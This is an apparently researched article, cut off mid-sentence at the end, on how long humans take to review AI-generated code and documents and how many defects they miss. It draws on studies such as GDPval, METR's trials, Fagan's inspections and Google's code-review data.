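# Human review of AI-generated code and documents: what it costs and how many errors it misses

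## What has to be measured to know whether checking is cheaper than producing?

In human review of AI output, a person examines work that an AI system has drafted and decides whether to accept, correct or reject it. Programmers review drafted code before it joins a product, doctors review drafted notes before signing them, and lawyers review drafted briefs before filing them. The practice assumes that a person can check AI work with much less effort than making it would take, and can check it well enough to rely on the result. Either assumption can fail while the other holds, since a reviewer can avoid all effort by not reading the work, or may catch every error by redoing the whole job but save no time.

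AI researchers have often started from the assumption that checking work takes less effort than producing it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) write in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that people typically find it faster and easier to evaluate AI output than to demonstrate the ideal output. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave the example of conference papers in the 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. By Leike's estimate, writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while four three-hour reviews take 12 hours in total. Even so, separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. The hours support the claim that evaluation is faster. The agreement rate only weakly supports the claim that it is easier, since two committees can both accept a paper that contains the same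 unnoticed error. Whether evaluation is easier than generation in general remains in dispute. Jason Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, for example, that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. The two therefore have to be measured for each kind of work.

Much of the oversight of AI systems now consists of users approving output, which protects them only against the errors they can catch in the time they are willing to spend checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models what happens when the cost of automating a task keeps falling but human time limits how far the cost of verifying it can fall. In the model, firms find it profitable to deploy unchecked work. The model is theoretical, and how worrying its result is depends on how large the cost of verification actually is.

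### Three comparisons

Review time means little without something to compare it with. Three comparisons are common, and the dataset in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has figures for all of them. The researchers collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations and had AI models attempt them. On the 220 published tasks, an expert took an average of 404 minutes to do the work by hand and 109 minutes to assess a model's version. GPT-5 produced its version in about four and a half minutes.

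On these figures, review takes about 24 times as long as the AI takes to generate the work, so it would take about two dozen experts to keep up with one running copy of the model. This ratio helps predict backlogs. For example, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of code changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% in a year while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. But the ratio doesn't show whether the expert gained anything by using the model.

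To know whether checking takes less time than producing, we have to compare the expert's review time with the time the expert would need to do the job. Here, review took 109 minutes and the job took 404, a ratio of 27%. That ratio describes the whole job only if the expert accepts every draft as it stands, so it supports the claim less strongly than it appears to.

The remaining comparison is between the time to review and then repair the model's work and the time to do the job by hand. Patwardhan and colleagues assume that the expert redoes the task from scratch whenever the model's version fails to beat a human professional's, which happened 61% of the time for GPT-5. The expected total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which makes the work 1.12 times as fast as it would be without the model. If the expert instead keeps asking for new attempts and reviews each one until a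 version passes, the work is 1.39 times as fast.

Claims about AI and productivity often use another ratio, the time a task takes by hand divided by the time the model takes to generate the work, which leaves out review. This ratio is 90 for GPT-5 but 327 for GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, because GPT-4o wrote faster. When the time for reviewing and redoing the work is included, GPT-4o's ratio is 0.87, so an expert would have finished sooner without it. Leaving out review therefore ranks the two models in the wrong order.

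The figure of 1.12 depends heavily on the assumption about repair. When other experts re-examined the drafts on which GPT-5 had lost, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and few people would redo such a draft from scratch. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an essay on measuring the time AI saves, replaces the assumption with a range. If failed drafts took no time to fix, the work would go 3.56 times as fast, so the true figure for this way of working lies between 1.12 and 3.56. The inputs are also rough. The 404 minutes are the experts' own estimates, which colleagues checked, and the 109 minutes come from graders who were ranking rival versions, which is a different job from approving a single one. Newer models write better drafts than GPT-5 did, which reduces the time spent on repairs, but reading a better draft with the same care takes just as long.

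Patwardhan and colleagues also did not measure how many errors the graders overlooked. Their calculation treats review as perfect.

### Reading time and waiting time

Many of the available figures on review come from software teams, whose tools log each step. A pull request, which Meta calls a "diff", is a bundle of code changes that an author submits for review before it joins the main code. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) lists the usual measures. "Pull request latency" runs from creation to closing, and "code review turnaround", a term from the code-hosting site GitHub, runs from the assignment of a reviewer to the completed review. Both can include time when nobody is reviewing the code, such as a weekend.

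Active review time is the time a reviewer spends examining the work, and waiting time is the time the work sits in a queue. The claim that checking takes less effort than producing is about active review time. Waiting delays the work and makes authors return to code they have half forgotten, but a reviewer can do other things while a pull request waits.

Meta (2022) tracked waiting time and reading time separately. Its "Time In Review" measures how long a change waits for a reviewer to act, and its "Eyeball Time" measures how long reviewers look at the change. The company wanted to shorten the wait, and it watched for any fall in Eyeball Time in case pressure for speed led reviewers to approve changes unread. Later figures from the same company are harder to interpret because they combine waiting and reviewing into one measure, "diff review wall time". Adams and colleagues report that its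 median was 35% lower for changes that passed through an automated review system than for changes that people reviewed. Either shorter queues or less reading could explain the drop, and some of the changes in the automated system had no human reader.

Even an accurate record of active review time is weak evidence of care. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) describes an eye-tracking study of practitioners who reviewed code, some of it labelled as written by a large language model (LLM). Participants said they reviewed the labelled code more carefully, but the main difference was that they looked at it for longer. Their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length on labelled and unlabelled code, which the researchers interpret as equal thoroughness. Jump length is an indirect measure of thoroughness, though, and the number of errors the reviewers found is the direct one.

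### Detection rates

A defect is an error that the owner of the task would want corrected, such as a bug, a wrong dose or an invented citation. The detection rate is the share of the defects in the work that reviewers find. An escaped defect is one that remains after review. A false alarm is something reviewers report as a defect that isn't one.

Without a detection rate, a review time is not evidence for or against the claim, because a reviewer can finish faster by missing defects. For example, suppose that a report takes 300 minutes to write by hand, and that an AI draft of it contains ten defects, all of which the organisers planted. Two people review the same draft. Each defect they report takes five minutes to deal with, whether it is real or a false alarm, and each defect they miss later takes up 30 minutes of somebody else's time.

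| | Careful reviewer | Quick reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Active review time | 100 min | 20 min |
| Defects found, out of 10 | 9 | 3 |
| False alarms | 1 | 0 |
| Dealing with reported defects | 50 min | 15 min |
| **Time on the clock** | **150 min** | **35 min** |
| Escaped defects | 1 | 7 |
| Later cost of escaped defects | 30 min | 210 min |
| **Total** | **180 min** | **245 min** |

The quick reviewer finishes almost two hours before the careful one and appears to have saved 265 of the 300 minutes. When the later work on escaped defects is counted, however, the careful review takes over an hour less in total. The quick reviewer left work for someone else, who will also have to discover that it needs doing. Which review takes less time overall depends on how long each escaped defect takes to deal with. At ten minutes each instead of 30, the quick review would take less, 105 minutes against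 160. Lijo uses this relationship to calculate a break-even point, and similarly contrasts a "stopwatch view" of saved time with a "ledger view" that follows the work until someone uses it.

The example also needs a defect count for the report written by hand, since people make errors too. If the 300-minute version would have gone out with eight defects, even the quick reviewer delivers something slightly better in far less time. Lijo therefore proposes a blind audit, in which the auditor checks finished work without knowing which pieces had AI help. A detection rate alone is not enough for that comparison, because the number of defects missed also depends on how many the draft had. A reviewer who finds 90% of ten defects misses one, as does a reviewer who finds half of two.

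False alarms have to be measured separately from detection rates because a reviewer, human or AI, can catch every error by rejecting everything. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 AI models on judging small pieces of hardware-design code. Two of them, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, each accepted only 1.8% of the faulty pieces, but GPT-4.1 rejected 58.8% of the correct ones, compared with 14.9% for gpt-oss-120b. Someone who saw only the detection rates would think the two models equally useful and, if they chose GPT-4.1, would spend a lot of time looking for bugs that don't exist.

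The severity of missed errors also has to be measured. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people who checked the step-by-step record of an AI agent that operates a computer. With the detailed display then in use, participants missed small errors that had large effects. An error rate that counts a misspelling and a wrong dose as one defect each would hide this pattern.

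### Planted and natural defects

Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many defects there were, which nobody knows in ordinary work. Researchers therefore plant defects before the review begins, so that the total is known and every reviewer faces the same test. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), for example, put 48 issues into 12 programs. It based them on a published taxonomy of issues found in code reviews and left out any that were too easy to spot, such as bugs that crash the program. Most of the 48 were problems that make code harder to maintain, such as duplicated code. Only 22% of the issues in the Java programs and 36% in the Python programs were functional faults, so an overall detection rate from that experiment would be a poor measure of how well reviewers find bugs.

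The usual objection to planted defects is that they may differ from natural defects, the errors that arise in ordinary work. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022), which concerns the testing of automated bug-finding programs, notes that an inserted bug may use variable names that no programmer would choose, or send data along a path that makes no sense in the rest of the program. Such clues make a bug easier to find. Mahmud measured the effect on 42 designs that existed in both a planted and a natural version. The 12 AI reviewers missed 9 of 504 planted bugs (1.8%) and 28 of 504 natural ones (5.6%). Mahmud suggests that this is because a planted bug often changes one visible symbol, whereas an LLM's own mistake sits inside code that the model generated to look right.

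Planting defects can also make the measured detection rate too low. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and to confirm that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. People found these bugs harder to catch than the natural ones in the same study, and the planted bugs were more severe on average. But a person had already noticed each of the natural bugs, which made them an easy sample. A detection rate from planted defects may therefore be too high or too low, depending on how the experimenters planted them.

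Natural defects are realistic, but their total number is again unknown. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compares security flaws that reviewers of Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, caught with flaws that they missed. Reviewers were more likely to catch a flaw recognisable from a few lines of code, such as a wrongly calculated buffer size, and more likely to miss one that required running the code or understanding a larger part of it. The comparison is good evidence about which flaws are hard to see, but it cannot give a detection rate because flaws that nobody has found appear in neither group.

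A middle course is to collect natural defects that a test has already exposed and give them to fresh reviewers. Mahmud did this with LLM-written code that had failed in simulation. The number of errors is known and the errors are real, but they are only of the kinds a test can expose. The test can also be wrong. In six of Mahmud's original 120 pairs, the supposedly faulty version worked correctly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six pairs accounted for half of the bugs that the AI reviewers had apparently missed.

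No test can be run on a document such as a brief or a clinical note, so the closest substitute is a second, more thorough review by someone else. This review gives a minimum count of defects, since auditors miss some too. Lijo points out that if auditors miss the same share of defects in AI-assisted and unaided work, the audit will understate the difference between the two but cannot create one where none exists.

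## How fast and how accurately do people review code written by other people?

Since the 1970s, programmers have recorded how long their reviews take and what they find. For most of that time they were reviewing colleagues' code, so the records give a baseline for judging the review of AI output. The figures come from two practices, formal inspections and pull requests, and a rate measured in one doesn't apply to the other.

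### Inspections and pull requests

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes IBM's formal inspection process. A team has about four members: the program's designer, its coder, a tester, and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project. The designer first explains the program to the group, though Fagan considers this step unnecessary for a code inspection. Each member then studies the material alone, using a list of the types of error that recent inspections found most often.

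At the meeting that follows, a reader, usually the coder, paraphrases the work aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once. The others interrupt with questions. When the team finds an error, the moderator notes its type and severity and the reader moves on, because Fagan thought a team works best with one objective at a time. The coder later fixes the errors and the moderator checks the fixes. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

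For systems software, Fagan gives a rate of 125 lines an hour for individual preparation and 150 for the meeting. For a thousand lines, each of the four team members spends 8 hours preparing and almost 7 in the meeting, which comes to about 59 person-hours, or 17 lines per person-hour. Repairs add another 16 hours. Teams found fewer errors after two hours of inspecting, so Fagan allowed at most two two-hour sessions a day, enough to cover 600 lines. A team inspecting business software at the insurer Aetna was faster, preparing at 709 lines an hour and covering 539 an hour in the meeting.

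Even so, inspection could save more time than it took, because Fagan estimates that repairing an error late in a project costs 10 to 100 times as much as repairing it early. In one IBM project, the design inspection saved a net 94 programmer hours per thousand lines and the code inspection saved 51. A third inspection, held after the programmers had tested their own units, took 20 hours more than it saved.

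Most organisations now use a much lighter process than inspection. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) studied the practice at Google through interviews, a survey and the logs of 9 million changes. An author prepares a change, looks over the differences between the old and new code and the results of automatic checks, and sends it to a reviewer. The reviewer reads it on screen at a convenient time and attaches comments to particular lines. The author replies or uploads a new version until the reviewer approves. The median change modified 24 lines, and over 80% of changes needed at most one round of comments. Most had a single reviewer, who approved the change without comment. Inspections are still used where failure would have serious consequences. NASA, for example, recommends peer reviews or inspections for all software on which safety or the success of a mission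 depends.

### Hours per week

Sadowski and colleagues found that Google's developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing code over five weeks in late 2016, with a median of 2.6 hours. To measure active review time, the researchers grouped each developer's actions on a change into sessions, ending a session when more than ten minutes passed without an action.

Developers' own estimates are higher. In a 2013 survey by Bosu and Carver, open-source developers estimated that they spent an average of 6.4 hours a week reviewing code. Microsoft developers who were asked the same question estimated 4.7. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015), a Microsoft paper, cites that survey for an average of six hours but doesn't mention that the respondents worked on open-source projects. Among the research software engineers in *Peer Code Review in Research Software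 Development* (2025), 84% reported five hours or less.

Some of the gap between Google and the surveys may come from how review time was measured. Logs don't record conversations at somebody's desk, and people estimating from memory may count interruptions. In a 40-hour week, though, the lowest and highest figures, 3.2 and 6.4 hours, are only 8% and 16% of working time.

### Reading rates and the size of a change

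The most widely repeated reading rates come from SmartBear, which sells a code-review tool and studied how Cisco used it over ten months ending in May 2006. The company's own account, *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, published by AgileConnection, covers 50 developers, 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines of code. It recommends reviewing about 200 lines at a time, and never more than 400, at no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour. SmartBear concludes that a reviewer who goes faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

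These limits are based on "defect density", the number of defects that reviewers reported per thousand lines. Density fell as reviews got larger or faster, and SmartBear concludes that reviewers became less effective. But nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Very large changes are often generated code or deletions, as Sadowski and colleagues observe of Google, and people read simple code quickly. Large changes and simple code probably contain fewer defects per line, so density would fall even if reviewers always caught the same share. SmartBear has also advertised that reviewers who keep to its limits will find 70–90% of the defects, but density alone can't support that figure. The advice to stop after an hour is also weakly supported, because SmartBear derives it by dividing its limit on lines by its limit on speed, though it adds that other studies agree.

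Cisco's own reviews averaged 1,280 lines, more than three times the recommended maximum, though a few very large reviews may account for that average.

People now apply the same limits to AI-written code. In *Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument*, Depierre (2026) uses limits of 400 lines and one hour per review to calculate that a developer who reviews properly can commit at most a few thousand lines a day, and more realistically under a thousand.

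Better evidence that faster reviews miss more defects comes from the Personal Software Process, a training programme in which developers log their time and every defect they find. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs from it, one of 371 and one of 246. They found that slower reviews removed a larger share of the defects, even after allowing for differences in the developers' ability. Developers who reviewed 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in code and nearly two-thirds of those in designs. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), which draws on data from the same kind of course, reports that design reviews found 53% of defects.

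The developers in these courses reviewed their own programs. They already knew what the code was for, which saves time, but they could also repeat the misunderstanding that had caused the defect. The figures are therefore only a rough guide to how quickly and accurately someone else would review the code.

Large changes are harder to review for reasons besides haste. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites evidence that reviewers perform worse on larger and more complex changes. It also cites a correlation between working memory and success at finding "delocalized" defects, which reviewers can see only by combining code from different places. At Microsoft, Czerwonka and colleagues found that the share of useful comments fell as the number of files in a change rose, noticeably from about 20 files.

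A defect's position in a change can also affect whether reviewers find it. In *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 participants reviewed a five-file change with two unrelated bugs planted in it, one in the first file and one in the last. Which bug came first varied between participants. The odds of finding one of the bugs were 64% lower when its file came last. If half of reviewers would find that bug in the first file, only about a quarter would find it in the last. Position made no difference for the other bug, so fatigue or loss of interest doesn't affect every defect equally.

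*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) compared reviews of changes that mixed several concerns with reviews of the same work divided into separate changes. Participants who reviewed the divided changes raised fewer false alarms but found no more defects.

### How many defects reviewers find

Fagan reports some of the highest detection figures for human review. In the 4,439-line Aetna program, design and code inspections found 38 errors per thousand lines. Testing found another 8 and six months of use found none, so the inspections caught 82% of the errors found. In one systems-programming project, the two inspections found about two-thirds of the errors reported during development.

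Because these were natural defects, the percentages cover only the errors that somebody eventually noticed. They also combine the results of two inspections, each by a whole team. Fagan notes that in the systems project each inspection alone found less than two-thirds of the errors, and one person reading the code once would presumably find even fewer.

Experiments on programs with known faults avoid the problem of not knowing how many faults there were to find. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1987) gave four small programs to 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students. The participants looked for faults by reading the code, by running it on inputs chosen from its specification, and by running tests that reached every statement. The professionals found the most faults, and found them fastest, when they read the code. According to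 *Inspection is 80% faster than testing*, a summary by the software-quality organisation IfSQ, they found about 80% more faults per hour that way.

That headline is too general, since the three methods didn't differ in faults found per hour among the students. The participants also worked out what each small piece of the program did, combined the pieces into a description of the whole, and compared that description with the specification, which few people who approve a pull request do. And because reading and testing are both ways of checking code, comparing them can't show whether checking takes less time than writing.

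Reviewers do worse on security flaws. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven. More experienced developers were not reliably more accurate, and the developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also reported more that didn't exist. Some reviewers may therefore have found more vulnerabilities partly because they were more willing to report a suspicion.

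Braz and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, examined why people miss a flaw that is fairly easy to fix. A program with improper input validation accepts outside data without checking that it is safe, which can let an attacker insert commands. Of the 146 participants, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. Participants found the flaw more often when the code made a possible attack visible. Many of those who missed it found it on a second look, after the researchers warned them that the code contained a vulnerability.

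Those participants could evidently see the flaw but hadn't been looking for it. Another 60, or 41% of the total, missed it even after the warning. The 59% detection rate for this single, well-known kind of flaw is also an upper limit, because ordinary reviewers never get such an explicit hint.

### Individual differences and second reviewers

A second reviewer can catch some of the many defects that one reviewer misses. How many depends on how much the defects they miss overlap, which can't be worked out from an average detection rate alone. If two people each find half of the defects, and they miss defects independently of each other, together they find 75%. A third person would raise this to 87.5%. But if half of the defects are obvious to everyone and the rest are invisible to everyone, each reviewer still finds half, and the second adds nothing.

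*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections in Large Scale Software Development* compared teams of one, two and four reviewers on a live project. The researchers drew the reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers and observed 88 inspections. Teams of two found about as many defects as teams of four. Pull-request records from several companies and open-source projects led Rigby and Bird, whose work Sadowski and colleagues summarise, to a similar conclusion. The number of comments barely increased once a change had more than two reviewers, so Rigby and Bird judged two to be the best number.

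At Google, by contrast, changes with more reviewers did get more comments, but fewer than a quarter of changes had more than one reviewer. In both cases, the number of comments is a poor measure of defects found, since an additional comment may concern something trivial. The reviewer's knowledge of the code may matter more than the number of reviewers. Czerwonka and colleagues found that code authors judged 33% of comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, and about 67% by the reviewer's third time reviewing it.

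### What else review is for

Finding bugs is only one reason to review code. The employee who introduced code review at Google told Sadowski and colleagues that its main purpose was to make programmers write code that other people could understand. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) reports that developers at Microsoft named finding defects as their main reason for review, but the reviews found fewer defects than they expected. The reviews also spread knowledge of the code, kept team members aware of each other's work and led to better solutions.

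Code reviews find more maintainability problems than functional defects. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. Three-quarters did not affect the software's visible behavior, but fixing them made the code easier to understand and modify. Beller and colleagues (2014) found about the same 75 to 25 split between maintainability and functional changes made during review in two open-source projects, although *Same Scrutiny, More Time* gives the functional share in that study as 15%. At Microsoft, Czerwonka and colleagues found that about 15% of review comments pointed to a possible defect and at least half concerned maintainability. Of the 44 Google developers who answered a survey about a recent change, only two said that a comment had found a bug, but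 all 44 considered code review valuable.

These percentages describe what reviewers comment on, not what share of bugs they find. If programmers test their code before submitting it, few functional bugs may remain, and a reviewer could find all of them and still comment mostly on structure and naming. The title *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* therefore overstates what the paper's figures show.

Code review has purposes other than finding bugs, which makes a detection score harder to interpret. Experimenters usually plant functional bugs, so a participant who points out that a function will be impossible to maintain gets no credit, even if the owner of the code would want it changed. A reviewer who misses a bug may still learn the code well enough to repair it later. The hours in Google's logs cover all of these purposes, so dividing them by the number of bugs found would overstate how long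 each bug took to find. But someone who wants to know whether reviewed code is safe to run still needs the detection score, since clear code that several people understand can contain a serious flaw.

### Writing time and review time for one change

The median Google developer wrote about three changes a week and reviewed four. Median review time was 2.6 hours a week, or 39 minutes per change. *EngThrive* (2026), a paper on measuring developers' productivity, reports that the average developer spends only about 15% of the day writing new code. That is six hours in a 40-hour week, or two hours for each of the three changes. Reviewing an ordinary change therefore takes about a third as long as writing it.

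The table compares this with other ways of reviewing the same 24-line change.

| Way of reviewing | Review time | Share of two hours' writing | Share of defects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBear's upper limit, 400 lines an hour | 4 min | 3% | Unknown |
| Kemerer and Paulk, 200 lines an hour | 7 min | 6% | More than half, in the reviewer's own code |
| Google's practice, one reviewer | 39 min | 33% | Unknown |
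| Fagan's code inspection, four people | 84 min | 70% | Less than two-thirds, in systems software |

The gap between 7 and 39 minutes is partly real, because a reviewer at Google also had to read the surrounding code, write comments and return to check the author's corrections. The calculation accounts for the rest. The weekly hours include time spent on some very large changes, while the median change is 24 lines. The calculation also combines Google's figures from 2014 to 2016 with an average for developers in general.

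The estimate of writing time matters even more. Two hours covers typing new code but leaves out working out what to build, debugging and testing. If the whole week apart from reviewing counts as time spent producing three changes, each one takes about 12.5 hours, and 39 minutes of review is only 5% of that. This overstates the time per change, since the week also includes meetings and other work. Reviewing an ordinary change at Google therefore took somewhere between 5% and 33% of the time needed to produce it. There is no measurement of how many defects got through.

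## How much of a programmer's time goes into checking AI suggestions?

Programmers who ask an AI tool for code usually check the result before submitting it to colleagues. Company logs capture little of this checking because it happens in the programmer's editor, before a pull request exists. To measure the time spent, researchers have recorded programmers' screens and sorted each stretch of the recording by activity. Surveys that ask programmers to estimate the time are far more common.

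### Checking Copilot's suggestions in 2022

*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) reports an early measurement for GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that at the time suggested code whenever the programmer stopped typing. Twenty-one engineers, researchers and interns from one large organisation each had about 20 minutes for a small task, such as analysing a dataset or adding a feature to existing code. Immediately afterwards, they watched a recording of their session, which software had split at each moment when a suggestion appeared or the programmer responded to one, and labelled each segment with one of 12 activities. Participants labelled the segments themselves because some activities, such as thinking about a suggestion, can't be seen on a screen.

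Programmers spent 22.4% of the average session verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new code. Verifying and editing suggestions together took 34.3%, and everything connected with Copilot, including waiting for it and writing prompts, took 51.5%.

Copilot's logs would have given a much lower estimate of checking time. The simplest estimate from them is how long a suggestion stays on screen before the programmer accepts it. But programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion first and checked it later, either because accepted code is easier to read or because they wanted to see what Copilot would add next. For these suggestions, including the later checking raised the average time from 3.25 to 15.21 seconds and the median from 1.99 to 6.48 seconds. Programmers later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had checked before accepting,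 so an acceptance rate also overstates how much of the code was usable. The 22.4% figure already includes later checking, because participants labelled checking whenever it happened.

The study had no group working without Copilot, so it can't show whether the tool saved time. Just over half of the participants had never used it. Participants saw about four suggestions a minute and accepted only a third of them, so much of the checking went into code they didn't keep.

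### METR's randomised trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) compared how long programming tasks took with and without AI. They ran a randomised trial for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 real issues, such as bugs to fix or features to add, in large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers first forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use it. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers reported their active time on each issue, including time spent making changes after a colleague's review but not time spent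 waiting for that review.

Issues took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. The times they recorded for each issue were much more accurate. On the issues where these times could be compared with screen recordings, the recordings showed a slowdown of 25% and the developers' times showed 24%.

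The researchers labelled the recordings in steps of about ten seconds. On 44 issues where developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, or roughly 11 minutes of an average two-hour issue. They spent another 4% waiting for it. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's generations. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

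At the central estimate of a 19% slowdown, direct review time is too short to account for the slowdown. An issue that takes 100 minutes by hand would take 119 with AI, and reviewing and cleaning up, at 9%, would take about 11 of those minutes. Without that work, the issue would still take 108 minutes, or about 104 if the AI also answered instantly. This calculation applies a share from 44 issues to a slowdown measured on all 246. If the true slowdown was only 2%, at the bottom of the interval, review time would be more than enough to explain it.

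Some checking also falls under other labels. Running AI code to see whether it works counts as testing, and rewriting it may count as coding. Rejected generations also take time, since the developer has to describe the task, wait, read the result and perhaps test it before discarding it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to use AI to solve an issue before reverting all the changes and doing the work by hand. Becker and colleagues also found evidence that AI helped less because the developers knew their projects so well, the projects were large, and much of what a contributor needed to know was not written down. Over-optimism about AI may have kept the developers using it even though it slowed them down.

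In this example, review takes 11% as long as doing the job by hand, but the developer still finishes later than if they had done it by hand. As with the GDPval tasks, the ratio doesn't include the time spent on unusable drafts.

The 9% is well below the 22.4% in the Copilot study, but this doesn't show that checking had become faster. Mozannar and colleagues' participants labelled their own thoughts, while METR's researchers labelled what they could see developers doing. METR's tasks were also longer, and its developers knew the code. Neither study measured what share of errors developers caught. In METR's trial, developers spent an average of 15 minutes making changes after a colleague's review when they could use AI and 9 minutes when they couldn't, but the difference was not statistically significant.

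### Why the follow-up became unreliable

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated in a February update that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers the data unreliable.

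The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier. The trial therefore missed many of the developers and tasks likely to benefit most from AI, so METR thinks its estimates of the time saved are probably too low.

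Timing tasks had also become harder. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and some had trouble saying how long the original task had taken.

METR believes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. It bases this largely on conversations with participants, and it calls its own data very weak evidence for the size of the change. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzes the same data and estimates a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted large savings. This supports the point about missing tasks. If developers held back tasks of this kind, leaving them out lowered the average speedup.

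METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates speedups without requiring anyone to give up AI. It covers 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff who used the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work, and METR divided this by the time the staff had spent. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats them as a soft upper bound, partly because people choose tasks that suit the agent and do some that they would otherwise have skipped.

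These figures are also a poor guide to how long people spend checking, because METR counted only the ten-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message to the agent. Someone who read a long change for half an hour without typing would add almost nothing to the total. The method can also overcount, since one short message counts as ten minutes.

### Watching agents work

A coding agent may search files, edit code and run commands for several minutes before it has a result for the programmer to review. *Why AI Agents Still Need You*, a 2025 study of 19 developers working on 33 issues, found that the developers followed the agent's work live for 84% of their prompts, although the tool let them do other things at the same time. They reviewed the code changes or the agent's explanation after 75% of its responses.

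How much time developers spend checking an agent's work depends on whether watching the agent counts as checking. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, treat monitoring the agent, reading its reply and reviewing its changes as separate activities. They recorded ten experienced developers using Copilot as an agent on unfamiliar code, then asked them to explain the result. One participant couldn't explain the solution even though the code passed most of the tests. The groups of participants who most often asked the agent to check its work spent the least time testing it themselves. The sample is too small to generalize from these results.

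*Code with Me or for Me* (2025) compares Copilot with a coding agent and finds that the agent reduced users' effort but not necessarily the total time. The researchers suspect that verification takes a larger share of time with agents than the 22.4% in Mozannar and colleagues' study, but their own design couldn't separate verification from other work. Their measure of effort, which averaged more than 12 minutes, combines understanding what the agent did with writing the next prompt.

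Waiting has become a larger part of some sessions. *One Tool, One Taste* (2026) analyses recordings of "vibe coding", in which people build software mainly by describing what they want. The tool was generating for a quarter of the recorded time, and users just waited for 61% of that quarter. They spent most of the second half of a session inspecting results, but the median look lasted nine seconds. A reviewer reading 200 lines an hour, the pace associated with more thorough review in Kemerer and Paulk's data, would cover half a line in that time. Many short looks can add up, but they are better suited to checking whether a page works than to reading its code.

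A programmer's wait depends on the size of the task. In *SWE-chat* (2026), which draws on logs of real sessions, agents worked for an average of 6.3 minutes after a request to write code. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) usually gave agents tasks that took a minute or less when working on production software, though some let agents run for 20 minutes or more on prototypes. A programmer can easily watch a one-minute task from start to finish, but watching a 20-minute one uses up much of the time the agent was meant to save.

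### Survey estimates

The most specific survey figure is that developers spend a median of 11.4 hours a week reviewing AI-generated code, by their own estimates, which would be 29% of a 40-hour week. *The Quality Tax* (Fuqua, 2026) attributes the figure to a survey of nearly 2,900 developers. It comes from *AI Coding Tool Adoption 2026* (2026) by Digital Applied, a digital agency that sells AI services and recruited respondents partly through its own clients and partners.

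There are several reasons to distrust it:

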